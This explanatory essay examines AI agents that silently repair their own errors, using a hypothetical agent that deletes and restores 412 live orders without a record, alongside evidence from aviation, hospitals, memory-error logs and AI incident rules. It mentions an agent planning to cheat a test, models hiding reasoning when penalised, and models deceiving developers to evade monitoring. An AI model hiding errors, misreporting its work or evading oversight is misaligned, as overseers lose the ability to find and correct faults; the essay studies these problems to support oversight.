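A receipt reporting success lowered the completion rate from 45% to 28% when the change was absent from the database, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was present. The researchers later ran six more models. Of the eight, six clearly depended on whether the receipt matched the database, and a seventh did by a less strict statistical standard.

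These results apply only partly to silent repairs. The readers were all models, and a person might be more suspicious of a tidy history, or might not read it. The harmful versions also covered errors that nobody had repaired, whereas the 412 orders are back in the table.

In one comparison that comes closer, the researchers corrected the value in the grid before handing it over, and again compared the original history with the rewritten one. The rewritten history lowered the score for two of three models, by 5.5 and 7.5 points, and had no clear effect on the third. The drop is hard to interpret because the rewritten history now agreed with the grid, so a mismatch between the two can't explain it. The result is only some reason to doubt that a rewritten history becomes harmless once the error is fixed.

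The main result may apply more directly to errors that outlast a repair, such as the one in the revenue report. Anyone who works from that report has a figure that is still wrong and a history that shows no error. This is an analogy, since the experiments did not include reports or copies that outlasted a repair.

Recording errors also carries a risk. In the AppWorld results, a receipt that reported failure when the change was already in the database made successors do worse. In 40 of the 65 kinds of task, the change had added a new row. In those tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of its runs when the receipt falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when the receipt truthfully reported success. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference. The wording may account for some of the effect, because the failure receipt stated outright that no data had changed, while the success receipt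 was not as explicit.

Suppose the agent had logged "deleted 412 live orders at 09:14" and nothing else. Another agent that read the entry the next day might restore the orders from the backup a second time. If the database didn't reject the duplicates, revenue would be €32,960 too high instead of too low. An entry about an error therefore has to include its repair, or it will mislead the next reader into thinking the error still needs fixing.

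### Pilots who missed a change

Evidence about people comes mainly from aviation, where researchers use the term "automation surprise" for the moment when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links these moments to a wider loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. It cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately.

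Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training for this model. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left the autothrottle on. At that speed, the autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, only three of the 16 realised that they had missed a step.

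During the approach, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely, but they concluded that a missing indication is a poor way to tell someone about a problem. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

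People are much better at noticing a change when the system signals it in a way that is hard to miss. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reviews two later simulator studies in which instructor pilots had to spot changes that the automation made without a command. Some had only the usual text display, while others also had cues at the edge of their vision or a vibration on the wrist. Both kinds of cue improved detection without disturbing the pilots' other tasks. Under the heaviest workload, pilots with the vibration noticed nearly every change. The vibration's position on the wrist also showed which of two changes had occurred, and pilots misread only seven of 168.

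A user whose agent silently repaired an error is in a different position from these pilots. The changes in the simulator were still in effect when the pilots looked, so a careful check could reveal them. None of the experiments tested people after a change had already reversed itself. The pilots could also watch a display throughout the flight, while the user who asked for the merge may have been in a meeting.

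Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation mostly concerned trained operators and machines with fixed functions, not ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks. In the incidents they studied, what people could know, see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the system did before a person was next involved. An agent that checks in every few minutes might mention the missing orders before the revenue report reaches anyone. If an agent works overnight, the user's knowledge of the system dates from the previous evening, and the error window may fall when the company runs its reports and backups.

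## Finding the cause once the error has been removed

A user who learns about the 412 orders can rerun the revenue report and needs to do nothing else. The maintainer has more to do, because the column is still named "archived" and the next agent to clean up after a merge may misread it too. *Root-cause analysis* means finding the condition that produced an error so that somebody can remove that condition.

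Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how people run and maintain agents, describes the task as finding which component caused an anomaly and where in the run it first occurred. For the 412 orders, the answer would be the agent's delete command at 09:14. That doesn't help the maintainer much, since the agent has already reversed the command. The maintainer still needs to know why the agent chose it and why the database allowed it.

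An investigator therefore needs five kinds of evidence, and a repair affects each of them differently.

| Evidence | In the system after the repair | In the raw log |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong state | Gone, because the agent put the rows back | Not shown directly, but a replay can rebuild it |
| The order of events | Gone from the orders table if the rows have their old timestamps | Present, if each command has a time |
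| What the agent had seen | Uncertain, since names and notes may have changed since | Present, if the log includes full results |
| Why it acted | Absent | Absent, unless the log also includes the agent's written reasoning |
| The conditions that allowed the action | Usually still there | Partly visible, since a successful deletion shows that the agent had permission |

Restoring the rows doesn't change the column name or the agent's permissions. Someone who knows about the deletion could probably still find its cause weeks later. But by putting the rows back, the agent has removed the sign that something needed investigating.

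### From the deletion back to the column name

Suppose the maintainer does hear about the deletion. The command at 09:14 selected rows marked "archived". The log shows that just before this, the agent listed the table's columns but didn't open any description of them, so it had only the name to go on. The maintainer looks for a description and finds none. The accounts department knows that "archived" refers to the invoice, but nobody wrote this down.

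*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, has a category called "Insufficient Context" for errors that occur because the model's input lacked essential information. The maintainer should check that missing information caused the error before writing a description. *PIVOT* (2026), which traces agents' wrong answers back to their source, found that agents most often failed by ignoring information they had. If the agent read a clear description and deleted the orders anyway, a better description might not prevent the same error.

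The maintainer still has to explain how a misreading led to a deletion. To merge duplicate customers, an agent has to move orders from one customer number to another and delete the surplus customers, but it never has to delete an order. This agent's account could delete rows from any table, perhaps because whoever set it up chose the broadest role. If the account had had a narrower role, the agent would have received an error message at 09:14 and the orders would not have been deleted.

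The possible fixes prevent different mistakes. Removing the agent's permission to delete orders would stop it from deleting them for any reason, but it could still misread "archived" and leave live orders out of a sales summary. Renaming the column "invoice_archived" should prevent both mistakes, but not deletions with other causes. A written description of the column helps only if agents read it. The maintainer could probably do all three in an hour, unless other programs depend on the old column name.

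People may disagree about whether the fault lies with the agent or the database. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and instructs it to find the first failure and treat the final one as a symptom. A fault in the environment still counts as an environment fault even if the agent also handled it badly. By the same reasoning, the column name should still count as a fault when the agent recovers well. But the judge also compares the agent with an ideal one that explores carefully, and such an agent would have checked what "archived" meant before deleting anything. The maintainer can rename the column and also tell the agent to check before it deletes, without settling which was at fault.

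### No failure to start from

Now suppose nobody tells the maintainer, who opens the orders table at noon. The table has the right number of rows with the right contents, and the name "archived" looks as harmless as it did the day before. The maintainer has no reason to open the log and no wrong result to trace back to its cause.

Most research on tracing agents' failures also starts from something visibly wrong. *PIVOT* works backwards from an incorrect final answer to the earliest decision that could plausibly have led to a correct one. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes individual steps in a failed run and tests whether the result improves. *ReCast* (2026) labels the root causes of 1,496 failed runs, and it identified the failures by comparing final answers with reference answers. By that test, the customer merge would count as a success, so nobody would look for a root cause.

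This is sensible for research, since a known failure gives researchers something definite to explain. But a maintainer who relies on these methods will examine the causes of fewer errors as the agent gets better at repairing them.

Dokme and colleagues included the 1,517 attempts that had passed their task's test when they replayed runs to look for errors, because a pass doesn't show that every earlier action was right. They could do this only because each task came with a reference solution, which a company asking an agent to merge its customer records doesn't have.

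In September 2025, Anthropic described a similar case, in which three infrastructure bugs had intermittently made Claude's answers worse since August. Anthropic said its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The faults were in the systems that run the model, and this wasn't a silent repair in the sense used here. Anthropic learned of the problem from user complaints, but a user whose orders table is correct has no reason to complain.

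### Nurses who fixed the problem and moved on

The best-known evidence that quick fixes hide causes comes from hospitals. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, and on interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose all but one of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so bad nursing is unlikely to explain what they found. About a third of the hours came from one small hospital, though they judged its incidents typical of the rest.

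They counted 194 failures. They called 166 of them problems, meaning that something a nurse needed was missing or wrong, or that something got in the way. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did unnecessarily or incorrectly, and that could have been avoided if information already available had reached the right person.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, because the nurse got past the shortage without addressing its cause. The patients had clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the people who supplied the linen didn't learn that they had sent the first unit too little.

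Second-order problem solving also acts on the cause. In another case, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the oncology floor and left the child in a specialised bed that intensive care needed back. The oncology nurse arranged the bed's return and then, unusually, phoned the intensive-care manager to explain what had happened so that it wouldn't happen again.

This study is the source of the often-quoted figures that nurses applied a quick fix 93% of the time and reported the problem 7% of the time. The 93% covers about 154 of the 166 problems, in which the nurse did what was necessary to continue caring for the patient but neither told anyone nor looked into the cause. The 7% is a share of nurses' responses and includes anything that called attention to the situation, even a phone call, so it isn't a rate of formal reports or of problems solved.

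The figures have changed a little in retelling. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving...*, an article for hospital staff, says "93% of all nurses in a study" used quick fixes. That would be 24 of the 26 nurses, which differs from the original claim. The article also gives 92% and 7% from a 2001 report by Tucker, Edmondson and their colleague Steven Spear, in which only one response changed the system to make the problem less likely to return.

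Neither figure shows how often nurses reported their own errors. Only about 11 of the 28 errors (39%) were incorrect actions by the nurse, which is 6% of all the failures. The true share was probably higher, because people don't notice their own errors while making them and the researchers were watching from the nurses' point of view.

Even so, the deletion of the 412 orders closely fits Tucker and Edmondson's definition of an error. The accounts department knew what "archived" meant, but the agent deleted the orders because it didn't have that information. Nurses also commonly faced problems caused by missing information. The hospital study is therefore a reasonable guide to how causes remain after quick fixes, but a poor guide to how often agents will fail to report their own errors.

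Hewitt and Chreim come closer to that question in *Fix and forget or fix and report* (2015). They interviewed 40 staff at a Canadian hospital about safety problems that staff could resolve themselves. A resident described a patient who had received short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. The nurses called the resident, they checked the patient's blood sugar, and "everything was fine", so nobody filed a report. A nurse gave the example of picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing the mistake and putting it back. Managers wanted reports of such near misses, but the nurse said staff "would drown in paperwork".

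Most of those interviewed preferred to fix a problem and forget it. The interviews were with selected staff and volunteers, so they are better evidence of why people do this than of how often. But one physician argued for reporting hazards before they cause harm, such as two patients with the same last name in neighbouring beds. A column called "archived" that marks live orders is the same sort of hazard.

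Hospitals have an advantage here, because nurses remember things and talk to each other. The resident and the nurses all knew about the insulin. One nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study woke at 4 a.m. and phoned the unit about something she had forgotten to tell her replacement. A nurse who borrows linen every weekend knows that the unit keeps running short, even if she never reports it.

An agent may start its next session with no memory of the last one, unless somebody has given it a way to keep notes. It may also lose access to its earlier reasoning partway through a session. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, that cleared older reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour. Anthropic meant to clear the reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. If something like this happened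 during the merge, even the agent that deleted the orders might be unable to explain why.

According to Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*, a nurse's average task took two minutes, while documenting a problem could take seven. An agent can write a paragraph in seconds. Somebody still has to read it, but lack of time is a much weaker reason for an agent to leave a problem unrecorded than for a nurse.

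### What an investigator of agent incidents needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods of accident investigation from fields such as aviation. They trace incidents to three sources. "System factors" come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. "Contextual factors" belong to the particular job, such as unclear information or access to more tools than the task requires. "Cognitive errors" are observable faults in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. (They use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.)

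In this scheme, misreading the column was a cognitive error, while the column's name, the missing description and the overly broad permission were contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident but treat them as results of the other factors. An investigation that stopped at "the agent misread the column" would therefore have missed what led to the misreading.

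To test such explanations, they want investigators to have three kinds of information, which would look like this for the merge:

| Information | For the 412 orders |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, covering the inputs and outputs of the model and the code around it | The merge request, the list of columns, the delete command, the database's replies and the agent's written reasoning |
| System documentation and access | The exact model version and settings, recent changes to the agent's set-up, and a way to run it again |
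| Information about tools | The database permissions and who granted them, any notes on the tables, and the table's state before, during and after the agent's work |

The state during the work is easy to overlook, but it is essential for investigating a silent repair, because copies from before and after would show no deletion.

These activity logs contain much more than the raw log, and some of it may be private. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest including redacted extracts in the incident report, while developers and the companies that deploy agents keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them.

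But someone has to open an investigation before anyone asks for the logs. They define an incident as something that causes harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to an incident. If nothing had read the orders table between 09:14 and 09:31, the deletion would have been a hazard at most. They say their framework can be used for hazards too, but the EU AI Act duty they discuss covers serious incidents, so a company would have to choose to investigate a repaired deletion. It can do so only if it knows the deletion happened.

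### Is the full raw log enough?

A maintainer might reply that a complete raw log makes a separate record unnecessary. The log contains the delete command, the time it ran and the later restoration, and anyone who wants to know more can replay the commands on a copy. Kaya and colleagues' replays show that this can work very well.

Software is also getting good at finding causes in logs. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a tool whose first guess at the root cause was right in 94.9% of 550 cases. *AgentFixer* (2026) describes two more tools. One searched a 200-megabyte log and found why two agents had failed at a shopping task. The other reported a critical problem, a field named "applications" where the system expected "available_apps". This resembles the "archived" error, but the wrong field name broke a formatting rule and so left a visible fault, whereas the database accepted "archived" without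 reporting an error.

All this helps once somebody knows which log to examine. If the company runs 200 agent sessions a month, each with 59 actions (the median that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found for coding work), that makes 11,800 actions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 33 hours, and the reader would probably pass over the deletion anyway because it looks like ordinary tidying.

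Automatic checks could do much of this reading. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a system in which a language model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and software checks every step against them. A rule that merging customers must never reduce the number of orders would catch the deletion at 09:14, but a rule against deleting live orders might not, because applying it requires knowing that rows marked "archived" are live.

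The objection is partly right. A company that ran good checks on every session, and saved each result where the maintainer would see it, could do without the agent's own account of some errors. But the saved results would then be a record in addition to the raw log. The checks would also miss errors that nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as the one the agent found when it worked out why the table was short.

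The cause can be hard to find even with the right log open. For *ReCast*, three language models each named the step that had caused a run to fail. All three agreed on 766 of the 1,496 failures (51%), two agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 needed manual review. A common mistake is to choose the step where the problem became visible. In *AgentTrace*, a plain language model used for comparison made 173 errors, 47.4% of them of this kind. In the case of the 412 orders, such a model might pick the row count that came up short instead of the deletion that caused it.

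Logs are also kept for a limited time. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some customers. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if they need to investigate. After a silent repair, nobody has a reason to extend that period. If the company found out months later that its 09:20 backup lacked 412 orders, the developer's copy of the log could already be gone. The company can keep its own logs for longer, but it has to decide that before it knows which ones it will need.

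The agent's reasons are the hardest thing to recover. The written reasoning in an activity log can be very useful. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that had plainly written out its plan to cheat on a test. But they also cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and that penalising models for what they write can teach them to hide bad behaviour. If the maintainer asks a new session why the orders disappeared, it can only read the log and suggest a plausible explanation, as a person reading the log would.

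A better test is to change the suspected cause and run the task again, as *CausalFlow* does with individual steps. The maintainer could restore a copy of the database from before 09:14 and run the merge ten times without a description of the column, then ten times with one. Suppose the agent deletes live orders in six of the first ten runs and in none of the second ten. If the description made no difference, the chance of all six deletions falling in the first group would be about 1 in 185, so the missing description was very probably part of the cause.

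To reproduce the error, the maintainer needs the earlier copy of the database, the same model version and the original instructions. All three are probably available on the afternoon of the merge. A year later, the company may have overwritten the backup and moved to a newer model. A test on the newer model would show only whether it also misreads the column.

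## Counting how often the same error returns

Once the maintainer knows about the 412 orders, they have to decide how much work the error deserves. It lasted 17 minutes, the agent fixed it, and the worst known consequence was a report that understated revenue by 2%. A busy maintainer could reasonably leave the column's name alone unless the same error happens every day, and a single case can't show whether it does.

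### What a rare fault adds up to

A *fault* here means the lasting condition behind an error, such as the misleading column name. In an invented example, a large company gives its agents 2,000 tasks a day, one fault causes an error in 1 task out of 500, and 2% of the agents' repairs fail. The agents make 4 such errors a day, or 1,460 a year. About 29 of those do damage, or one every 12.5 days on average.

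Errors that the agent repairs successfully can also cause problems. If each error lasts 17 minutes and one hourly job reads the affected table, about 400 of the repaired errors will get into a report before the agent fixes them, though each would look minor on its own.

Suppose also that the maintainer treats one or two records of an error as flukes and starts looking for a cause at the third. At 4 errors a day, the third record arrives on average after 3 ÷ (4 × recording share) days, where the recording share is the fraction of errors that are recorded.

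| Recording share | Average wait for the third record | Errors by then | Failed repairs by then, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 days | 3 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.5 days | 6 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 15 days | 60 | 1.2 |

If every error is recorded, the maintainer can start work after about 18 hours, almost certainly before any repair has failed. The first damage will probably come before the third record if only 5% of errors are recorded.

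The arithmetic assumes that agents are equally likely to record any error. If they mention only the repairs that failed, the maintainer will hear of 29 errors a year instead of 1,460. The maintainer might then decide the fault is rare and spend their time on better backups.

### A separate session each time

Each of the 1,460 errors happens in a different session. A clerk who had deleted live orders twice would stop trusting the word "archived", but an agent with no memory of earlier sessions may repair the error perfectly every time and be just as likely to make it again the next day.

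The users can't see the series either, since each sees only one finished task. All the evidence is in the raw logs, but each log contains only one deletion and one restoration. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the risks of AI systems often build up across sessions, so checking any single moment will miss them. Their paper is a perspective without new data, but it describes this problem well.

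A recurring error is even harder to notice when the work is spread over many companies. If a company runs 200 sessions a month, a fault that appears in 1 task out of 500 causes an error every two and a half months and a failed repair about once in ten years. Even if the company recorded every error, it would wait seven and a half months for the third record, and if it recorded only 5% of them, it would wait twelve and a half years.

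Now suppose the fault lies in the agent, which tends to read "archived" as "finished with" wherever the word appears. About 300 companies of this size would together have the 4 errors a day, and none would have much reason to worry. Only the agent's developer, or someone who collected records from all the companies, could see the pattern. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see a hazard before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it.

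### Memory that logs its own corrections

The closest engineering parallel is error correction in computer memory. Bits in memory sometimes flip from 0 to 1 or back, so a typical server stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which let it find and correct a flipped bit. The program that requested the data gets the right value with no sign that anything was wrong. If too many bits flip at once, the server can detect the error but can't correct it, and usually has to shut down.

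Unlike an agent that repairs its errors silently, the server logs each correction. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, used two years of such logs from the MareNostrum supercomputer in Barcelona. A log entry gives the time, machine, memory module, and exact row and column. When several errors arrived within a tenth of a second, the log kept the exact number but the details of only one, so a complete count doesn't require a full description of every error.

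*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) covers most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines had at least one corrected error, and 1.3% had an uncorrectable one.

The cause of a single corrected bit error is hard to determine. A cosmic ray may have flipped the bit and left no damage, or the chip may have a defect that will corrupt the same bit again. Repeated errors in the log made it possible to distinguish these explanations. In more than 85% of cases, a module with one corrected error had another within the month, and the worst fifth of the affected modules produced over 94% of all the errors. Cosmic rays would not keep hitting the same modules, so Schroeder and colleagues concluded that physical defects probably caused a large share of the errors, which earlier work had mostly attributed to random flips.

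Corrected errors also gave some warning of uncorrectable ones. Depending on the type of machine, a module was 27 to more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month when it also had a corrected one. Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same month. But the chance of an uncorrectable error after a corrected one was still only 0.1% to 2.3% a month. Replacing every module that had a corrected error would therefore mostly discard modules that were not about to fail, and Schroeder and colleagues thought this worthwhile only where downtime was very expensive.

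Later work has improved the predictions, but not by enough to make them reliable. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *M2-MFP*, collected logs from over 70,000 memory modules with corrected errors in Huawei's cloud. More than 1,700 of these modules failed during nine months of 2024. Their system uses both the number of errors and their location in the module. In a trial on live servers, about 32% of its alarms were correct, and it predicted 45% of the failures.

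Some memory modules fail without any earlier corrected errors to serve as a warning. In *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three types of server processor. Of the modules that failed, 73% had earlier corrected errors on one type, 42% on another and 82% on the third.

Even a weak warning can be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Boixaderas and colleagues trained a program to decide when to protect a running job, for example by saving its progress, which they assumed would take two minutes of one machine's time. The program based each decision on the warnings in the log and the work that a crash would destroy. In tests on historical logs, it cut lost computing time by 54%. The maintainer's options also take little effort, since renaming a column is far less work than replacing a server's memory.

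The same logs also show the difference between counting errors and counting faults. MareNostrum had 333 uncorrected errors, but many came in bursts, and only 67 remained after Boixaderas and colleagues kept just the first in each burst. With the agents, the maintainer can judge from the count of 1,460 errors how much trouble the fault causes. To plan the work, the maintainer also needs to know that all of them come from one fault. They can work this out only if the records of the same error share a detail, such as the column name.

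### When the count falls

Memory makers have since moved some of the correction inside the chip, where the server can't log it. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) describes chips that correct single-bit errors and hide all information about the correction from the rest of the system. This is a problem for engineers who design further protection, companies that test the chips they buy, and researchers. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) adds that manufacturers don't publish how the correction works. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), recent types of memory such as DDR5 correct many errors this way, which reduces the number visible from outside. A data centre that switched to DDR5 could therefore see its count of corrected errors fall even if just as many bits were flipping.

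The same can happen with agents, because the number of records is the number of errors multiplied by the share that agents record. Suppose the agents make 120 errors in one month and record 60 of them, then record 30 the next month. They may have made fewer errors because somebody renamed the column in half of the company's databases. Or they may have made just as many, but stopped mentioning the ones they had already fixed because somebody told them to keep their reports short.

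To tell these apart, the maintainer needs a second way of finding errors that doesn't rely on the agents' own entries. One option is to search all the raw logs for pairs of changes that cancel out. The search can miss errors as long as it finds about the same fraction each month, here a third.

| | First month | Next month, if errors halved | Next month, if recording halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (unknown to the maintainer) | 120 | 60 | 120 |
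| Errors the agents recorded | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors the log search found | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Of those, errors the agents had also recorded | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The agents' records look the same in both versions of the second month, but the search results differ. If the errors halved, the search finds half as many as before, and the agents have still recorded half of them. If the agents became half as likely to record an error, the search finds as many as before, and the agents have recorded only a quarter of them.

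This method can fail if the search and the agents tend to miss the same errors. The maintainer can check for this by giving agents test tasks on a copy of the database, with the misleading column still in place. An independent monitor can count the errors and repairs, and the maintainer can compare those counts with the agents' records. Twenty repaired errors a month would be too few, since a drop from ten records to five could easily be chance, but with 100 repaired errors, a drop from 50 records to 25 would be clear.

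The maintainer should also check how many tasks the agents did. If they did half as many merges, fewer errors would not be a sign of improvement. The number of failed repairs is a poor guide over short periods, because 29 a year is only two or three a month.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United's internal safety scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

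In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA's analysts send out alerts about hazards such as confusing charts, so a crew's mistake at one airline can lead to a warning at another. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules also require near misses to be investigated without blame.

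The United crew's near miss resembles a silent repair that only one company knows about, because the crew escaped harm but the ambiguous instruction was still there for the next crew. NASA warns against using its report counts as rates because reporting is voluntary. The number of reports on a hazard is at best a minimum for how often it occurs, and a rise may only mean that more people have heard of the problem. An agent's employer has an advantage over NASA because it can search the raw logs and estimate how many errors went unreported.

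### Whether small errors foretell large ones

Many safety programmes have counted small accidents in the belief that large ones follow in a fixed proportion. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Critics object that nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's original records are lost, and that small accidents may have different causes from large ones.

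An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a panel led by James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its US refineries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls does little to stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that large US airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended, if anything, to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful airlines record more of their incidents.

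Corrected memory errors do not always predict serious ones well. In *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips and is common in AI hardware. Over two years they recorded 466 million corrected errors and 3,334 uncorrectable ones that needed immediate action. When they used the corrected errors to predict the serious ones, only 22.2% of the alarms were right, and they caught only 15.4% of the serious errors. They suspect that heavy use causes most of the corrected errors, while hardware faults, such as broken connections between the layers, cause the serious ones.

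In their data, servers that had at least ten corrected errors within a minute were more likely to have a serious error at some point (26% against 16%), so the two may be linked. But the ratio between them doesn't appear to be fixed. This memory had about 140,000 corrected errors for each serious one, compared with about 13,500 for each uncorrected one on MareNostrum.

A ratio can also change when only the repairs improve. Schroeder and colleagues found similar rates of corrected errors across types of machine, but three to eight times fewer uncorrectable errors on those with stronger error correction. If the share of the agents' repairs that failed dropped from 2% to 0.5%, the number of successful repairs per failure would rise from 49 to 199.

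The objection about different causes barely applies to the 1,460 errors, because the 29 that do damage are the same error as the rest, with the same cause, and differ only in whether the repair worked. It applies much more strongly to a total of all an agent's repaired errors. A thousand typing slips in scratch files are very little evidence of whether the agent will delete a production database. A maintainer should therefore count each fault separately and be wary of treating a falling total as proof that a disaster is less likely.

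### What the AI incident rules count

Most AI incident rules apply only after harm has happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deletion of the 412 orders would not qualify. The OECD's definition covers less severe cases but also requires actual harm.

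California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also mostly requires companies to report an incident only if it causes harm. It does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring without causing harm, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. An agent that falsified its logs might conceivably meet it, but one that truthfully reported "duplicates merged" would not. Gomez and colleagues assessed the rules as of April 2026 and found no binding AI framework that required companies to report near misses.

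Voluntary schemes are broader; the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm. But such collections depend on press coverage and submitted reports, and an error repaired without a record leaves nothing to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They conclude that AI has no widely used system for tracking near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

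*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends a system for reporting harm that AI causes after its release. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want mandatory reports to include near misses too. The usual objection is that this would burden the people who write and read the reports. The company with the misleading column would have to send 1,460 reports a year about one fault, although a single report on the series would be more useful and much less work.

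The rules would need to say when to group separate events. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, including whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, an idea they tested on ten cases. Two of the cases, involving faked sexual images and psychological harm from chatbots, reached the threshold for international action only when the assessors considered many small events together.

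EU finance rules already require banks and other financial firms to group IT incidents that share a root cause. One threshold for a major incident is a cost of more than €100,000. If each failed repair cost a bank €8,000, a single failure would be far below that threshold, but 13 would add up to €104,000. Successful repairs outnumber failures by 49 to 1 and would have revealed the fault much sooner, but they would probably add little or nothing to the total.

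## Judging the agent's reliability when errors are missing

A maintainer counts one fault to decide whether it is worth fixing. An overseer has to decide how far to trust the agent as a whole, for example whether it may work overnight or take on another department's data. Most overseers would start from the share of tasks that ended badly. A task ends badly only if the agent makes an error and then fails to repair it, so, with at most one error per task:

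share of bad outcomes = error rate × (1 − repair rate)

An agent's error rate is the fraction of tasks in which it makes an error, and its repair rate is the fraction of those errors that it repairs. When the agent doesn't record its repairs, the overseer sees only the errors that remain, and agents with very different error and repair rates can leave the same fraction of tasks with errors.

### Two agents with the same results

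Suppose agent A makes an error in 1% of its tasks and repairs none of them. Agent B makes an error in 10% of its tasks and repairs 90% of those errors without leaving a record. Both leave 1% of their tasks in a bad state. The company using them then moves both to a system where backups are often missing, so B can repair only half of its errors.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
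| Errors | 10 | 100 |
| Bad outcomes with good backups | 10 | 10 |
| Bad outcomes where B repairs half | 10 | 50 |
| Bad outcomes where nothing can be undone | 10 | 100 |

B now does five times as much damage as A, although neither agent makes errors more often than before. The gap between the two recovery rates reported earlier suggests that a shift of this size in the repair rate is quite possible.

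Waiting for more results from the first system doesn't help. After 100,000 tasks each agent would have about 1,000 bad outcomes, so the overseer would have a precise estimate of a rate that is about the same for both. A complete record of errors would distinguish them in 100 tasks, because A would have about one entry and B about ten. If the overseer took five or more entries to mean B, they would misidentify A 0.3% of the time and B 2.4% of the time.

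The agents aren't quite equal on the first system either. If each of B's 90 repaired errors lasted 17 minutes and an hourly job read the data, about 25 of them got into a report.

### What a clean record can establish

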